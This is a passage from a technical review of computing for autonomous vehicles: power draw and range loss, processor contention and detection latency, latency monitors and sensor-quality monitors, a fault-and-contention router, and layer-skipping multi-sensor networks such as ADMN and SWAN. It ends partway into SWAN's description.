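Take a car that uses 15 kilowatt-hours per 100 kilometres and a computer that draws 1 kilowatt. At an average of 30 km/h, the trip lasts 3.3 hours and the computer uses 3.3 kilowatt-hours, which cuts the range by 18%. At 100 km/h, it uses 1 kilowatt-hour and cuts the range by 6%. (A real car needs more energy per kilometre at motorway speed, which makes the computer's share smaller still.)

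*The Architectural Implications of Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) contains an early and often repeated estimate that a computer with one CPU and three graphics cards would reduce a Chevrolet Bolt's range by 6%, or by 11.5% with storage and cooling included. The estimate assumes that the computer sits in the passenger cabin, where the air conditioner uses 77 watts to remove every 100 watts of heat. It also assumes that storage uses 8 watts for every 3 terabytes and that a detailed map of the United States takes up 41 terabytes.

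With both additions, the 1-kilowatt computer in the example draws 1.96 kilowatts. This reduces the range by 11.6% at 100 km/h, close to the 2018 figure, but by 30% at 30 km/h. A robotaxi with such a computer would therefore lose far more than 11.5% of its range in city traffic. Cooling the computer through a radiator would avoid most of the air conditioner's share of the power draw.

Car makers have used computers that draw less than this. Malawade, Odema and colleagues (2021), in *SAGE*, list the rated power of two NVIDIA driving computers and the expected power of a third. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Milestones in Autonomous Driving and Intelligent Vehicles Part I*, credit Huawei's with 352 trillion operations per second and an efficiency of one trillion per watt, which implies about 350 watts. The range losses below use the same example car and leave out cooling:

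| Computer | Trillion operations per second | Power | Range lost at 30 km/h | Range lost at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Drive PX2 | 12 | 250 W | 5% | 2% |
| Huawei MDC | 352 | about 350 W | 7% | 2% |
| NVIDIA AGX Pegasus | 320 | 500 W | 10% | 3% |
| NVIDIA Orin platform (2021 forecast) | 2,000 | 800 W | 15% | 5% |

Computing capacity rose about 170-fold from the PX2 to the Orin platform, while power draw rose only about threefold. Designers used the efficiency gain to run larger networks rather than to cut power draw.

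Malawade and colleagues propose running part of a neural network on a cloud server. In their tests, this cut the onboard computer's energy use by 36% with one low-resolution camera and by 56% with three high-resolution ones. Because the result then depends on a network connection, their system also keeps a full copy of the model on board.

*Denial of Deadline* (2026) studied a tracker that combined onboard detections with cloud detections and discarded any cloud result that took longer than 250 milliseconds. An attack that delayed the cloud's results lowered tracking quality by an average of 7.0 points on HOTA, a score that combines how well a tracker finds objects with how well it keeps their identities apart. The loss erased nearly all the benefit of using the cloud.

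### Programs that compete for the processor

The computer that runs the detector also locates the car on a map, tracks objects, predicts their movements and plans a path. When two programs need the graphics processor at once, it runs them in turn or divides its cores between them. A detector that needs 70 milliseconds on an idle processor takes 110 if it first waits for a 40-millisecond localisation job. Programs on separate processors can also slow each other down by competing for the same memory.

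In *Towards Safety-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2019) measured these delays on the road. Over three months, they recorded more than 200 hours and 2,000 miles of driving by test cars from Pony.ai, a robotaxi company. Each car carried a server-grade Intel CPU and an NVIDIA graphics processor. Perception accounted for 74% of the computer's response time, and processing LiDAR data took most of that.

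Many of the programs could run on either processor, but the usual arrangement sent all the neural networks to the graphics processor. Zhao and colleagues instead chose each program's processor and priority according to the surrounding traffic. In simulations based on their road data, this cut average response time by 35% and LiDAR processing time by 45%. Much of the original delay evidently came from how the programs shared the hardware.

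Delays also build on one another. The cars' LiDAR delivered a sweep every 100 milliseconds. Once processing took longer than that, the next sweep and every program that needed the result had to wait, and the total response time rose much more steeply. Some overruns lasted only a few frames, but others continued for more than 100, or over 10 seconds of driving.

### Delays in Apollo and Autoware

In *ADPerf* (2025), Pham, Costa and colleagues timed object detection in the driving systems Apollo and Autoware on a workstation with an RTX 3090 graphics card:

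| | Apollo | Autoware |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Recorded nuScenes drives | Simulated traffic |
| Average LiDAR detection time | 116 ms | 128 ms |
| LiDAR frames dropped | 52.7% | 6.8% |

Apollo's camera detector took only 8 milliseconds and its fusion step took 4, but fusion waits for the LiDAR result. At 116 milliseconds per sweep, Apollo can process 8.6 sweeps a second. The nuScenes LiDAR delivers 20, and Apollo always takes the newest and discards those in between. Apollo's default rate is 10 sweeps a second, so the test exaggerates the losses in normal use, but Apollo is too slow to process every sweep even at that rate.

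Autoware took longer but dropped far fewer frames. Its LiDAR probably ran at the slower default rate, and its stages may have processed successive sweeps at the same time.

Detection time also grew with the number of objects. A straight line fitted to Apollo's times starts at 101 milliseconds and adds about 0.8 milliseconds for each detected object, so 40 objects would add about 32 milliseconds. The network does the same work on every sweep, but it proposes many overlapping boxes, which later software compares to remove duplicates. This comparison can take four times as long when the number of boxes doubles.

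### From delay to distance

Developers often set a limit of 100 milliseconds from sensing to decision. Lin and colleagues derive it from human drivers, whose fastest possible actions take 100 to 150 milliseconds. The distance a car needs to stop shows what exceeding the limit costs. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network...*, write it as

$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2a} + vL$$

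where *v* is the speed, *a* the braking deceleration and *L* the delay. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the car travels 2 metres during a delay of 100 milliseconds and 5 metres during one of 250. The longer delay therefore puts it 3 metres further along before it can respond.

Travelling three metres further before braking can cause a crash. If a car braking at 7 metres per second squared would have stopped just short of an obstacle with the shorter delay, it hits the obstacle at about 23 km/h with the longer one. Dropped frames add to the delay. An object that appears just after a sweep stays unseen until the next, and if the software drops that one, the car, at 10 sweeps a second, travels another 2 metres before the following sweep.

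Driving simulators often fail to show how delay affects driving. In *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) criticise Bench2Drive, a benchmark built on the CARLA simulator, because its synchronous simulation cannot realistically represent a model's computing time. *SWIFT* (2026) added the delay back by keeping the previous steering, throttle and brake commands in force while simulated traffic moved on. Its driving score fell from 75.6 with a delay of 100 milliseconds to 50.2 with 500 and 11.3 with 1,000.

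Weng and Yun tested networks that steer directly from one camera's images in the CARLA simulator, and found that driving failed at much shorter delays. They tested each configuration on 12 drives, covering four routes at three traffic densities. With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, no more than a quarter of the drives included a collision. At 200 milliseconds, between 83% and 100% did, and at most one drive in 12 reached its destination.

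The safe delay evidently depends on the driving software. Tanaka and colleagues delayed the detections but nothing else, and their simulated vehicle lost only about 3% of its driving score with a half-second delay. In the other two experiments, the car also made decisions less often as the delay grew.

More frequent control decisions can help a car complete more of its route without much improving its overall driving score. In *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026), raising the control rate from 10 to 20 times a second increased route completion from 82.1% to 94.0%. The overall score barely changed because infraction penalties also grew as the car drove further.

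### Slow frames and lost tracks

Average processing time can hide a dangerous delay. If 99 frames take 80 milliseconds each and one takes 400, the average is 83, which is under the limit, but a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 8 metres during the slow frame. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend judging a system by its worst case or its 99.99th-percentile processing time, which only one frame in 10,000 exceeds. At 10 frames a second, that is still one slow frame about every 17 minutes.

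On the Pony.ai cars, the longest delays typically occurred in heavy traffic and near-accidents, when many close objects returned more LiDAR points to process. In one case, an SUV sped through a junction that the test car was about to enter. The computer recognised the SUV within one LiDAR interval and the car braked hard. Zhao and colleagues write that slightly slower perception would have caused a collision.

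They argue that even the worst-case time is a poor guide, because the same delay is harmless on an empty road. Their safety score compares the response time *t* for each frame with θ, the time available before the car gets too close to another vehicle:

$$\text{score} = k\,\big[\alpha(\theta^2 - t^2) + \beta(\theta - t)\big]$$

The factors α and β depend on the vehicles' speed and acceleration. The score is negative when the response comes too late, and in their preferred setting the weight *k* is twice as large for late responses. They used the score to compare five ways of assigning programs to processors. The safety score ranked one first, while the average, the worst case and the slowest 5% of frames each ranked a different one first. The choice of measure therefore matters, but the comparison does not prove that theirs is the best. They do report that it agrees with collision probabilities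 in their simulator.

Dropping late frames keeps the data current but leaves gaps in each object's track. Short gaps do little harm. In Pham and colleagues' tests on nuScenes, no more than two frames in a row went missing. The test that most slowed the type of detector Apollo uses added at most 0.34 metres of error to the predicted final positions of moving objects.

Longer gaps between detections can make the tracker lose an object. Pham and colleagues ran Autoware in a simulated lane change that it normally completed in 30 seconds, then added four vehicles to the neighbouring lane. The share of frames that took over 100 milliseconds rose from 13.8% to 23%, and the car stopped and did not move again, even when changing lanes was safe.

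The failure was traced to the tracker, which deletes an object after it has gone undetected for more than a second. When the object reappeared, the tracker treated it as new. Without a history of the object's movement, the software predicted its path badly and had to keep replanning, which takes a lot of computing. This is a single example, but it shows how late detections can add work for an already overloaded computer.

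### Scoring detections when they arrive

Streaming evaluation, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2020, counts lateness as error by comparing a detector's latest output with the current scene. If *y<sub>i</sub>* is the true scene at time *t<sub>i</sub>*, the score is

$$L_{\text{streaming}} = L\big(\{(y_i,\ \hat{y}_{\varphi(t_i)})\}\big)$$

where *L* is any ordinary accuracy measure and φ(*t<sub>i</sub>*) picks the last output finished before *t<sub>i</sub>*. A dropped frame needs no special penalty, because the old boxes simply stay in use and drift away from the objects.

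By this measure, a detector also sometimes does better by waiting. Suppose it needs 50 milliseconds per image and the camera delivers one every 33. When it finishes the first image, the newest is already 17 milliseconds old. If it starts on that image immediately, its result will be based on data 67 milliseconds old. If it waits 17 milliseconds for the next image, the result will come slightly later but the data will be only 50 milliseconds old.

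Peng and colleagues applied streaming evaluation to 3D detection on a Jetson AGX Orin. StreamPETR, which had scored 39.1 mAP on an RTX 3090, managed only 2.1 frames a second on the board and scored 29.9. Their own detector, LASP, predicts each object's path and moves the boxes along it until the next result is ready. They compared this with simpler remedies:

| Method on the AGX Orin | mAP |
|---|---|
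| Keep the last boxes in place | 30.4 |
| Move boxes at constant velocity | 33.1 |
| Speed up the network with TensorRT | 33.4 |
| Move boxes along predicted paths (LASP) | 35.3 |

The TensorRT version ran at 3.4 frames a second and LASP at 1.8, so good forecasts recovered more accuracy than nearly doubling the speed did. Moving the boxes at constant velocity recovered almost as much accuracy as TensorRT did.

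Uneven run times also cause problems for detectors that combine several past frames. Peng and colleagues found that accuracy drops when the gaps between frames differ from those in training, even before counting the delay. Contention makes these gaps uneven, so LASP accounts for the actual time between frames.

Even short delays can matter under a strict metric. In *Bend the Clock*, Sen, Cottereau and colleagues (2026) studied event cameras, whose pixels report changes in brightness as they happen instead of recording whole images. On driving data, perfect boxes scored only 73.0 mAP when they were 33 milliseconds late. The metric averages over overlap requirements of up to 95%, so it penalises a shift of a few pixels that would make no difference under the nuScenes distance limits.

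One detector learns to predict the scene 33 milliseconds ahead, which recovers 71% of the accuracy lost to delay and adds less than a millisecond. This fixed forecast suits the base network's average run time of about 30 milliseconds, but a tenth of that network's runs take more than 37 milliseconds.

*Understanding Dynamic Scenes at Gigapixel Scale* (2026) extends streaming evaluation to tracking, with a version of HOTA that uses the latest available output. The evaluation was designed for drone video so detailed that one frame can take seconds to process. Forecasts can update the estimated positions of known objects to account for such a delay, but they cannot add a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van after the frame is captured.

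## Estimating sensor quality and computing load while driving

A vehicle on the road has no labelled boxes to compare its detections with, so it cannot calculate its own mAP. It has to infer whether its sensors or computer are performing worse by using indirect signs, such as a blurred image, a sparse point cloud or a run of slow frames. Every sign misses some failures, and most appear late.

### Blur, light and dirt in camera images

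A common test for blur applies a Laplacian filter, which adds up the values of a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel's own value. The result is large at sharp edges and close to zero on smooth surfaces, so its variance over the image falls when the image blurs. The variance also falls when a car leaves a street of shopfronts for an empty road. *Deployment of Aerial Robots after a major fire of an industrial hall* (2021) used this test to discard blurred drone video, and compared each image with the average of the 20 images before and after it. A moving car cannot wait for later images, and an average of past ones would adapt to a lens that slowly loses focus, so the test would stop flagging the blur.

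Sensor noise can make a dark, grainy image pass as a sharp one, because independent noise with standard deviation σ in each pixel adds 20σ² to the Laplacian variance. Wang, Xie and Li (2025) show mathematically in *WLC* that two other popular measures have the same problem. Average gradient, the typical brightness change between neighbouring pixels, grows in proportion to σ where noise dominates. Histogram entropy, which measures how evenly the pixels spread over the brightness levels, grows by one bit each time the noise doubles. Entropy can still reveal an image that is almost entirely black, but at night it may rise because noise has made the image worse.

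Software can detect dirt on a camera lens by tracking distinctive points from frame to frame and counting how many remain visible. Points disappear when they reach a muddy patch, but also in darkness or behind a passing lorry. A network can learn to recognise dirt directly if it has enough pictures of dirty lenses, but *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) describes such pictures as scarce.

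Learned estimates have blind spots too. Aher (2026), in *DRIVE-C*, added 12 kinds of artificial damage to ten short driving clips and tested a network that rates the camera's health from 0 to 1. The ratings followed the severity of underexposure (a correlation of 0.77) and motion blur (0.73) fairly well. They barely followed snow (0.29) or defocus (0.12), and with sensor noise they moved slightly in the wrong direction (−0.16). Clean clips averaged only 0.38, compared with 0.28 for damaged ones, which leaves little room for an alarm threshold. The true ratings also came from the settings of the simulated damage, so even a perfect estimator would not say how many pedestrians a detector misses. (Wu and colleagues' SWAN uses a learned quality estimate to decide how much computation each sensor receives.)

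### Thin, scattered and faint point clouds

*L4DR* (2024) plotted the number of LiDAR points at each distance in K-Radar and found far fewer in bad weather, although the scenes also differed. A count alone is ambiguous because an open field returns fewer points than a narrow street, and in fog, false points near the sensor can replace the real ones lost.

*Detecting the Anomalies in LiDAR Pointcloud* therefore measures how scattered the points are. It divides each sweep into small cells and calculates the spatial autocorrelation of the distances in each:

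$$I = \frac{N}{W}\,\frac{\sum_i\sum_j w_{ij}\,(r_i-\bar r)(r_j-\bar r)}{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2}$$

*N* is the number of points in the cell, *r<sub>i</sub>* the distance to point *i* and *r̄* the average distance. The weight *w<sub>ij</sub>* can be larger for beams that point in nearly the same direction, and *W* is the sum of the weights. The value is near 1 when neighbouring beams hit the same car, because their measured distances are similar, and low or negative when they hit raindrops at random distances.

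The method then multiplies this value by a factor that grows as the average intensity drops below the sensor's normal level. The 1,550-nanometre LiDAR needed this factor because its clusters of false points in heavy rain looked solid. Unusually high intensity does not affect the score, since an ordinary road sign can cause it.

The researchers scored one sweep per second from more than 10,000 miles of truck driving. About 16,000 low-scoring sweeps contained real noise, mostly from rain, fog and dust, while about 250 were false alarms. Vehicles passing close by, power lines and vegetation caused over 95% of the false alarms. A stricter threshold removed more than 99% of the false alarms but kept only about 15% of the real cases. These counts cover only low-scoring sweeps, so they do not show how many bad sweeps scored well.

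Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over*, combined twelve measures of LiDAR data, including point count, density, intensity and the age of the latest scan. They trained a network to reproduce the pattern of these measures in clean air, and treated a large reproduction error as a sign that the LiDAR data had degraded. In smoke-filled tunnels, their ground robot then switched from LiDAR to radar to estimate its position.

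In one run, the robot switched after 78 seconds, 52 seconds before the LiDAR stopped delivering fresh scans. Without the point counts and densities, it switched only 5 seconds before the fresh scans stopped. The network processes 100 scans at a time, which span 20 seconds at 5 scans a second, and the software averages the last 50 errors. A sudden change therefore takes time to outweigh the healthy scans before it. A car at 40 kilometres per hour covers about 220 metres in 20 seconds, so road use would need a much shorter window.

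The network runs only when a scan arrives, so it cannot detect that scans have stopped. A separate rule switches to radar when the latest scan is more than 1.5 seconds old.

### What a detector's confidence leaves out

Monitoring a detector's own confidence scores takes no extra computation. For DETR, one of the five detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested, the average gap between confidence and the share of correct boxes rose from 0.44 on clear days to 0.58 at night. YOLO11m's scores stayed well calibrated at night, but they covered only the boxes it reported, not the people it missed.

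*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) found a similar pattern when it added fog to images of drones. The detector found fewer drones as the fog thickened, but the boxes it drew still overlapped the true ones by about 0.75. Falling confidence can give some warning, but it also fluctuates. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) found perception least stable in dense fog with a low sun. Averaging confidence over several frames makes it steadier but delays the warning.

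A detector's internal features may indicate missed objects better than its output does. Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, trained a small network to predict whether a detector had missed any object in an image, using features from four depths of the detector's backbone. On BDD100K with DETR, the network failed to flag 13% of the images with missed objects, compared with 42% for a predictor that used only confidence scores.

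Much of that gain probably comes from the predictors' different alarm thresholds. Given one image with a missed object and one without, the confidence-based predictor ranked the image with the miss as riskier 79.8% of the time, and the new one did so 80.5% of the time. On KITTI, the new predictor failed to flag 21% of the images with missed objects, compared with 18% for the confidence-based one. The new predictor adds less than a millisecond per image, but its alarm does not show where the missed object is or whether it matters.

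### Slow frames and hot chips

Recent frame-processing times are the most direct sign that a computer is falling behind, but they reveal a problem only after a frame has been slow. Monitors often track a high percentile of recent latencies to avoid reacting to a single outlier. For example, at 10 frames a second, the 95th percentile of the last 100 frames hardly moves until more than five have been slow, and it can then stay high for most of 10 seconds after the processor recovers.

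Latency alone isn't enough to identify the cause of a delay either. Liu, Wang and Shi found a correlation of 0.98 between the number of objects Faster R-CNN detected and the time it took to do the final processing of its bounding boxes, so a delay caused by a crowded street can be mistaken for contention for computing resources. For YOLOv3, the correlation was 0.43.

Running alongside a competing network made YOLOv3's run time much less regular, raising its standard deviation from 2% to 15% of the mean. For PINet, a lane detector, the standard deviation was about 30% of the mean with or without competition. A monitor that checked for irregular timing would therefore detect the competition when YOLOv3 was running but not when PINet was.

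Chip temperature can be used to predict thermal throttling before it begins. Lu and colleagues note that small boards have separate temperature sensors for the CPU, graphics processor, memory and package. In the earlier example, a chip in 45 °C air warms from 55 °C to its throttling point of 90 °C in 62 seconds. An alarm set at 85 °C would sound after 42 seconds, leaving 20 seconds to reduce the load. If the sensor reads 3 °C too low, the alarm would leave only 10 seconds. *Thermal-Headroom Routing for Efficient Robot Perception in Extreme Heat* (Roy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that forecasts the chip's temperature and picks a detector accordingly. Temperature can't be used to predict slowdowns caused by a power cap or a competing program.

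### A router that joins two estimates

An earlier router, described in *Belief-Space Perception Routing under Coupled Sensor Faults and Compute Contention* (Roy, Aggarwal and Yin, 2026), estimates camera faults and compute contention together but leaves out temperature. Roy and colleagues reasoned that the two may share causes. Crossing rough ground, for example, can splash mud on a lens and make the control software work harder.

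The router chooses between four detector configurations. C1 runs the large YOLO11x network on images 1,280 pixels wide, and C2 runs the same network on images 640 pixels wide. C3 and C4 run the small YOLO11n network at the same two widths.

Each estimate uses a hidden Markov model, which assumes that the system is always in one of a few states that software cannot observe directly. The model holds the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and the measurements that each state tends to produce. With every frame, it updates its belief:

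$$b_t(j) \propto p(o_t \mid j)\sum_i a_{ij}\,b_{t-1}(i)$$

Here *b<sub>t</sub>*(*j*) is the probability of state *j* at frame *t*, *a<sub>ij</sub>* is the probability of moving from state *i* to state *j*, and *p*(*o<sub>t</sub>* | *j*) is how likely state *j* is to produce the new measurement *o<sub>t</sub>*. The model then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

The camera model's four states are nominal, degrading, faulted and recovering. The model runs separately on Laplacian variance for blur, histogram entropy for light, and the survival of tracked points for occlusion. Each run gives a probability that the camera is in the faulted state, and the highest of the three becomes *b<sub>f</sub>*, the belief that the camera is faulty.

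The computing model has two states, nominal and contended, and gives *b<sub>c</sub>*, the belief that other programs are slowing the processor. Its measurements are the 95th and 99th percentiles of recent latencies and the number of frames waiting in the queue.

A simplified example shows why such a model lags. Suppose *b<sub>c</sub>* is 0.10, and contention continues from one frame to the next with probability 0.90 or, if absent, starts with probability 0.05. Before the next measurement, the belief becomes 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.135. If a slow frame is six times as likely under contention as without it, one slow frame raises the belief to 0.48, and a second in a row raises it to 0.84. The model therefore filters out most isolated slow frames, but it takes two in a row to produce a high belief in contention.

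The router joins the beliefs with a rule called a noisy-OR:

$$p_{\text{cont}} = 1-(1-b_c)(1-\kappa\,b_f)$$

Here *p*<sub>cont</sub> is the resulting probability of contention, and κ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly a camera fault counts as evidence of it. Roy and colleagues fitted κ on data they kept out of the test and got a value of about 0.80.

Suppose recent frames have been fast, so *b<sub>c</sub>* is 0.2, but the image has just turned foggy and *b<sub>f</sub>* is 0.9. The rule gives a contention probability of 1 − 0.8 × 0.28, or about 0.78, so the router drops C1, which would finish too late. With κ at zero, the probability would stay at 0.2 and the router would keep C1 until slow frames appeared.

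### Fewer missed deadlines when the link is imposed

To test the fault estimates, Roy and colleagues added blur, darkness and obstructions to real frames at known times. The models' balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty frames and the share of healthy frames classified correctly, was between 0.85 and 0.89. They detected a fault 3 to 6 frames after it began. At 10 frames a second, that is a delay of up to 0.6 seconds, during which a car at 40 kilometres per hour travels almost 7 metres. Models fitted on one recording and tested on another scored between 0.65 and 0.90.

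The routing test replayed real recordings on a computer with an Apple M5 chip, while a background program created contention. The researchers timed this load to coincide with camera faults, which produced correlations of 0.31 to 0.76 between the two. They then compared the joined rule with a router that estimated contention from *b<sub>c</sub>* alone:

| Recording | Frames with a camera fault | Deadlines missed, *b<sub>c</sub>* alone | Deadlines missed, joined rule | Reduction (points) |
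|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-road | 30.4% | 27.9% | 24.9% | 3.0 |
| Rain | 44.4% | 24.4% | 23.3% | 1.1 |
| Snow | 18.5% | 34.1% | 31.3% | 2.8 |
| Fog | 1.9% | 42.3% | 32.9% | 9.4 |
| Night | 12.7% | 37.1% | 31.3% | 5.9 |
| Dirty fisheye lens | 8.1% | 27.1% | 25.6% | 1.6 |

The snow result is uncertain enough to be compatible with no benefit.

Miss rates are high throughout because the deadline equals C1's median latency on an unloaded processor. C1 is late about half the time even without contention, so using it less often for any reason will reduce misses. This probably explains part of the fog result. Roy and colleagues attribute the 9.4-point gain to the severity of the fog episodes, but preventing every miss on 1.9% of the frames could lower the rate by only 1.9 points. Unless the scored frames contained more faults than the recording as a whole, the router must also have chosen detectors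 that need less computation on many frames without a fault. Its average agreement with C1's detections fell from 0.954 to 0.861 in fog, which fits that explanation.

Replacing the noisy-OR formula with a simpler rule made little difference. The simpler rule assumes contention whenever *b<sub>f</sub>* exceeds 0.5 and otherwise uses *b<sub>c</sub>*, and it came within half a point of the formula on every recording. In the example above, it would also drop C1. Even a router given the processor's true state did no better.

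In a control test, the same amount of contention arrived on a regular schedule, unrelated to the camera, and both routers missed exactly the same share of deadlines. The fitting step probably set κ to zero, because at 0.80 a camera fault should still have changed some choices. If a vehicle kept a high κ where camera faults and contention were unrelated, it would needlessly switch to a weaker detector whenever its camera degraded.

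It is also unclear how much the choice of configuration affects accuracy. Roy and colleagues scored the configurations that need less computing by how well they agreed with C1, with scores from 0.73 to 1.00 on rain frames. Against real labels on 500 of those frames, all four configurations scored between 0.19 and 0.22, and their order changed. The labels came from radar and were coarse, but these results give little support for treating C1 as the most accurate in rain.

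### Whether bad visibility and scarce computing coincide

The reductions in the table depend on a link the researchers created. To look for a natural one, they took eight real bad-weather recordings from RADIATE, a driving dataset, and replaced the artificial load schedule with one based on three measured proxies for workload: the detector's run time on each frame, the number of objects it found, and the time a separate program took to match visual landmarks between frames.

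None of the 24 combinations of recording and proxy showed a confirmed benefit from joining the estimates. One combination, from a rain recording, came close, with a reduction of 2.7 points and a *p*-value of 0.0024. With 24 tests, about one *p*-value should fall below 0.05 by chance, so the strongest result had to meet a corrected threshold of 0.0021. When the researchers measured that proxy again, the effect disappeared.

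This null result is evidence about the three proxies, but much weaker evidence about vehicles. The measurements came from replaying recordings on a development computer, with no planner or controller sharing the processor. They could not capture a controller's heavier computing load on a slippery road, or a chip warming up over an hour. A YOLO detector's run time is also a weak measure of scene difficulty, since it depends little on what the image shows.

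Bad weather could make thermal throttling either more or less likely. It often brings cold air, which cools the chip. The example chip, which heats toward 95 °C in 45 °C air, would settle at 60 °C in rain at 10 °C. Poor visibility can also reduce the computing load. When Liu, Wang and Shi added simulated rain of 200 millimetres per hour, PINet's mean run time fell from 229 to 190 milliseconds because the network produced fewer candidate lane pixels.

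Hot sunshine has the opposite effect, heating the computer while glare blinds the camera. A dust storm on a hot day also reduces visibility when the computer can tolerate little extra heat. Cluttered scenes add computing work, and the Pony.ai cars' computers were slowest in heavy traffic, where vehicles also hide one another from the sensors. Engineers can also create a link between poor sensing and limited computing time. A car that ran DiffFusion's slow image restoration only in bad weather would lose computing time when its cameras were worst.

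Whether camera faults coincide with more or less computing contention therefore probably depends on climate, season and software. The noisy-OR rule can't represent cases where they coincide with less, because a camera fault can raise its estimate of contention but never lower it. In cold rain, for example, the estimate might need to be lower, because the rain cools the chip and leaves few objects visible in the image.

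## Networks that divide a computing budget between sensors

When computing is scarce, a vehicle could switch to a smaller detector, or it could keep one network and run fewer of its layers, giving most of them to the sensor that currently provides more information. ADMN and its successor SWAN take the second approach. Both depend on a training method that makes a network's layers optional.

### Layers that a network can skip

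ADMN and SWAN use transformers, networks that first turn their input into tokens. Each token is a list of numbers describing, for example, one patch of an image. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds a correction to them. A computer can therefore skip a layer by passing its tokens on unchanged. In an ordinary network, skipping layers soon ruins the output, because the later layers were never trained on tokens that lacked the earlier corrections.

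*Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout* (Fan, Grave and Joulin, 2019) introduced LayerDrop, a way to train text networks so that engineers can later remove layers without retraining the rest. At every training step, LayerDrop skips each layer with a fixed probability, 0.2 in most of the paper's experiments. A 12-layer network then trains with 9.6 layers on average, in combinations that change from step to step, and learns to work without any particular layer.

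A text network trained this way and cut from 12 layers to 6 scored 82.9% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 82.3% for a 6-layer network trained from scratch. With three layers, the cut-down network scored slightly higher than one trained from scratch on the same test, but lower on a test of recognising paraphrases (75.1% against 79.4%). Removing every other layer worked almost as well as searching for the best combination, and the first and last layers mattered most.

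LayerDrop also works on images. ADMN's developers trained a 12-layer network to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, and then removed layers:

| Layers removed | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, LayerDrop training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.2% | 78.9% |
| 3 | 73.0% | 76.8% |
| 5 | 64.3% | 74.7% |
| 7 | 13.7% | 66.9% |

LayerDrop costs about two points when every layer runs, and saves more than 50 when seven are missing.

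Fan and colleagues give the best rate for skipping layers during training as 1 − *r*/*N*, where *N* is the number of layers in the network and *r* is the number that will run afterward. SWAN's tests use as few as 4 of 20 layers, for which the formula gives 0.8, but both ADMN and SWAN train at 0.2. A higher rate would probably improve results at the smallest budgets and worsen them when all the layers run.

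### How ADMN shares out its layers

*ADMN* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, extended LayerDrop to networks with several sensors. An earlier preprint of the same title (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with one 12-layer backbone for an ordinary camera and another for a depth camera, which measures the distance at each pixel. A small transformer fuses the two backbones' outputs.

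The researchers first train the backbones with LayerDrop and add random noise to the inputs. If one sensor's data is useless, skipping its whole backbone may be best, but LayerDrop at a rate of 0.2 would skip all 12 layers only about four times in a billion. The researchers therefore also skip each whole backbone 10% of the time, which teaches the fusion layers to cope with a sensor whose data has not been processed.

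They then freeze the network and train a controller to choose the layers. The controller shrinks each input to 100 by 100 pixels, passes it through a small network and condenses the results into a list of numbers that describes the noise in both inputs. It uses this list to score each of the 24 layers. If the budget is *L* layers, it runs the *L* layers with the highest scores, whichever backbone they belong to. The first layer of each backbone always runs, whatever its score, because training was unstable otherwise.

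This top-*L* selection is hard to train. Training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would change the error, but a small change in a score usually leaves the same layers selected and the error unchanged. ADMN adds random numbers to the scores, so that different combinations of layers get selected, and converts the results into positive shares that add up to 1. It still selects the top *L* layers, but calculates the weight changes as if it had used the shares, which vary smoothly with the scores. This shortcut is called a straight-through estimator.

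In one test with six layers, leaving out the random numbers and shares raised the error from about 25 centimetres to between 62 and 99 centimetres across three training runs.

### ADMN's tests and the small network that beat it

That test was part of a localisation task, in which the network had to find a remote-controlled car on an indoor track using cameras at three positions. Wu and colleagues added random noise to the images in three ways. "On/off" noise gave each sensor a 50% chance of extreme noise and otherwise left it clean. "Stepped" noise used several fixed levels, and "continuous" noise could take any level up to a maximum. The table shows the average error in centimetres:

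| Noise | Layers | ADMN | Layers split equally | Small network trained from scratch | All 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On/off | 6 | 24.9 | 104.0 | 46.6 | 21.1 |
| On/off | 12 | 21.8 | 27.4 | 48.2 | 21.1 |
| Stepped | 6 | 51.8 | 112.5 | 39.1 | 29.6 |
| Stepped | 8 | 37.5 | 97.6 | 36.7 | 29.6 |
| Stepped | 12 | 32.5 | 46.9 | 40.4 | 29.6 |
| Continuous | 6 | 53.8 | 117.3 | 49.4 | 31.6 |
| Continuous | 12 | 36.6 | 51.7 | 51.6 | 31.6 |

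ADMN does best with on/off noise, where one sensor is often useless and the other perfect. With six layers, it came within 4 centimetres of the full network's accuracy while cutting latency by about 60% and arithmetic by about 75%.

When both sensors are partly usable, six layers are too few to process both well. A small fixed network trained from scratch at that size beat ADMN, with an error of 39.1 centimetres against 51.8 under stepped noise. Its six layers were trained together, whereas ADMN's were trained in groups that usually included most of its 24. ADMN is more flexible, because the fixed approach needs a separately trained network for every budget.

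The other task was to recognise which of 27 activities a person was performing. With on/off noise and six layers, ADMN was right 64.1% of the time. Using all 24 layers raised this to 72.5%, while giving all six to the depth camera lowered it to 36.4%. Small networks trained from scratch scored 3.7%, the same as random guessing. They had not learned the task, so the result does not show how a properly trained small network would compare. With 16 layers and stepped noise, an equal split scored 42.9% and ADMN 42.4%, so careful allocation evidently matters only when layers are scarce.

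Both tasks are far simpler than driving, because each involves observing only one car or one person, and the noise does not resemble fog or rain. The controller also handles only one budget, so a computer whose capacity keeps changing would have to store several controllers and switch between them. Training one controller for the localisation task took 27 minutes on a desktop graphics card.

### SWAN's controller

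Some of the same researchers adapted the idea to 3D detection for driving. In April 2026, Wu and colleagues released SWAN, built on CMT, the fusion detector that held up best in the MultiCorrupt comparison. SWAN has 12 adjustable layers for the cameras and 8 for the LiDAR.

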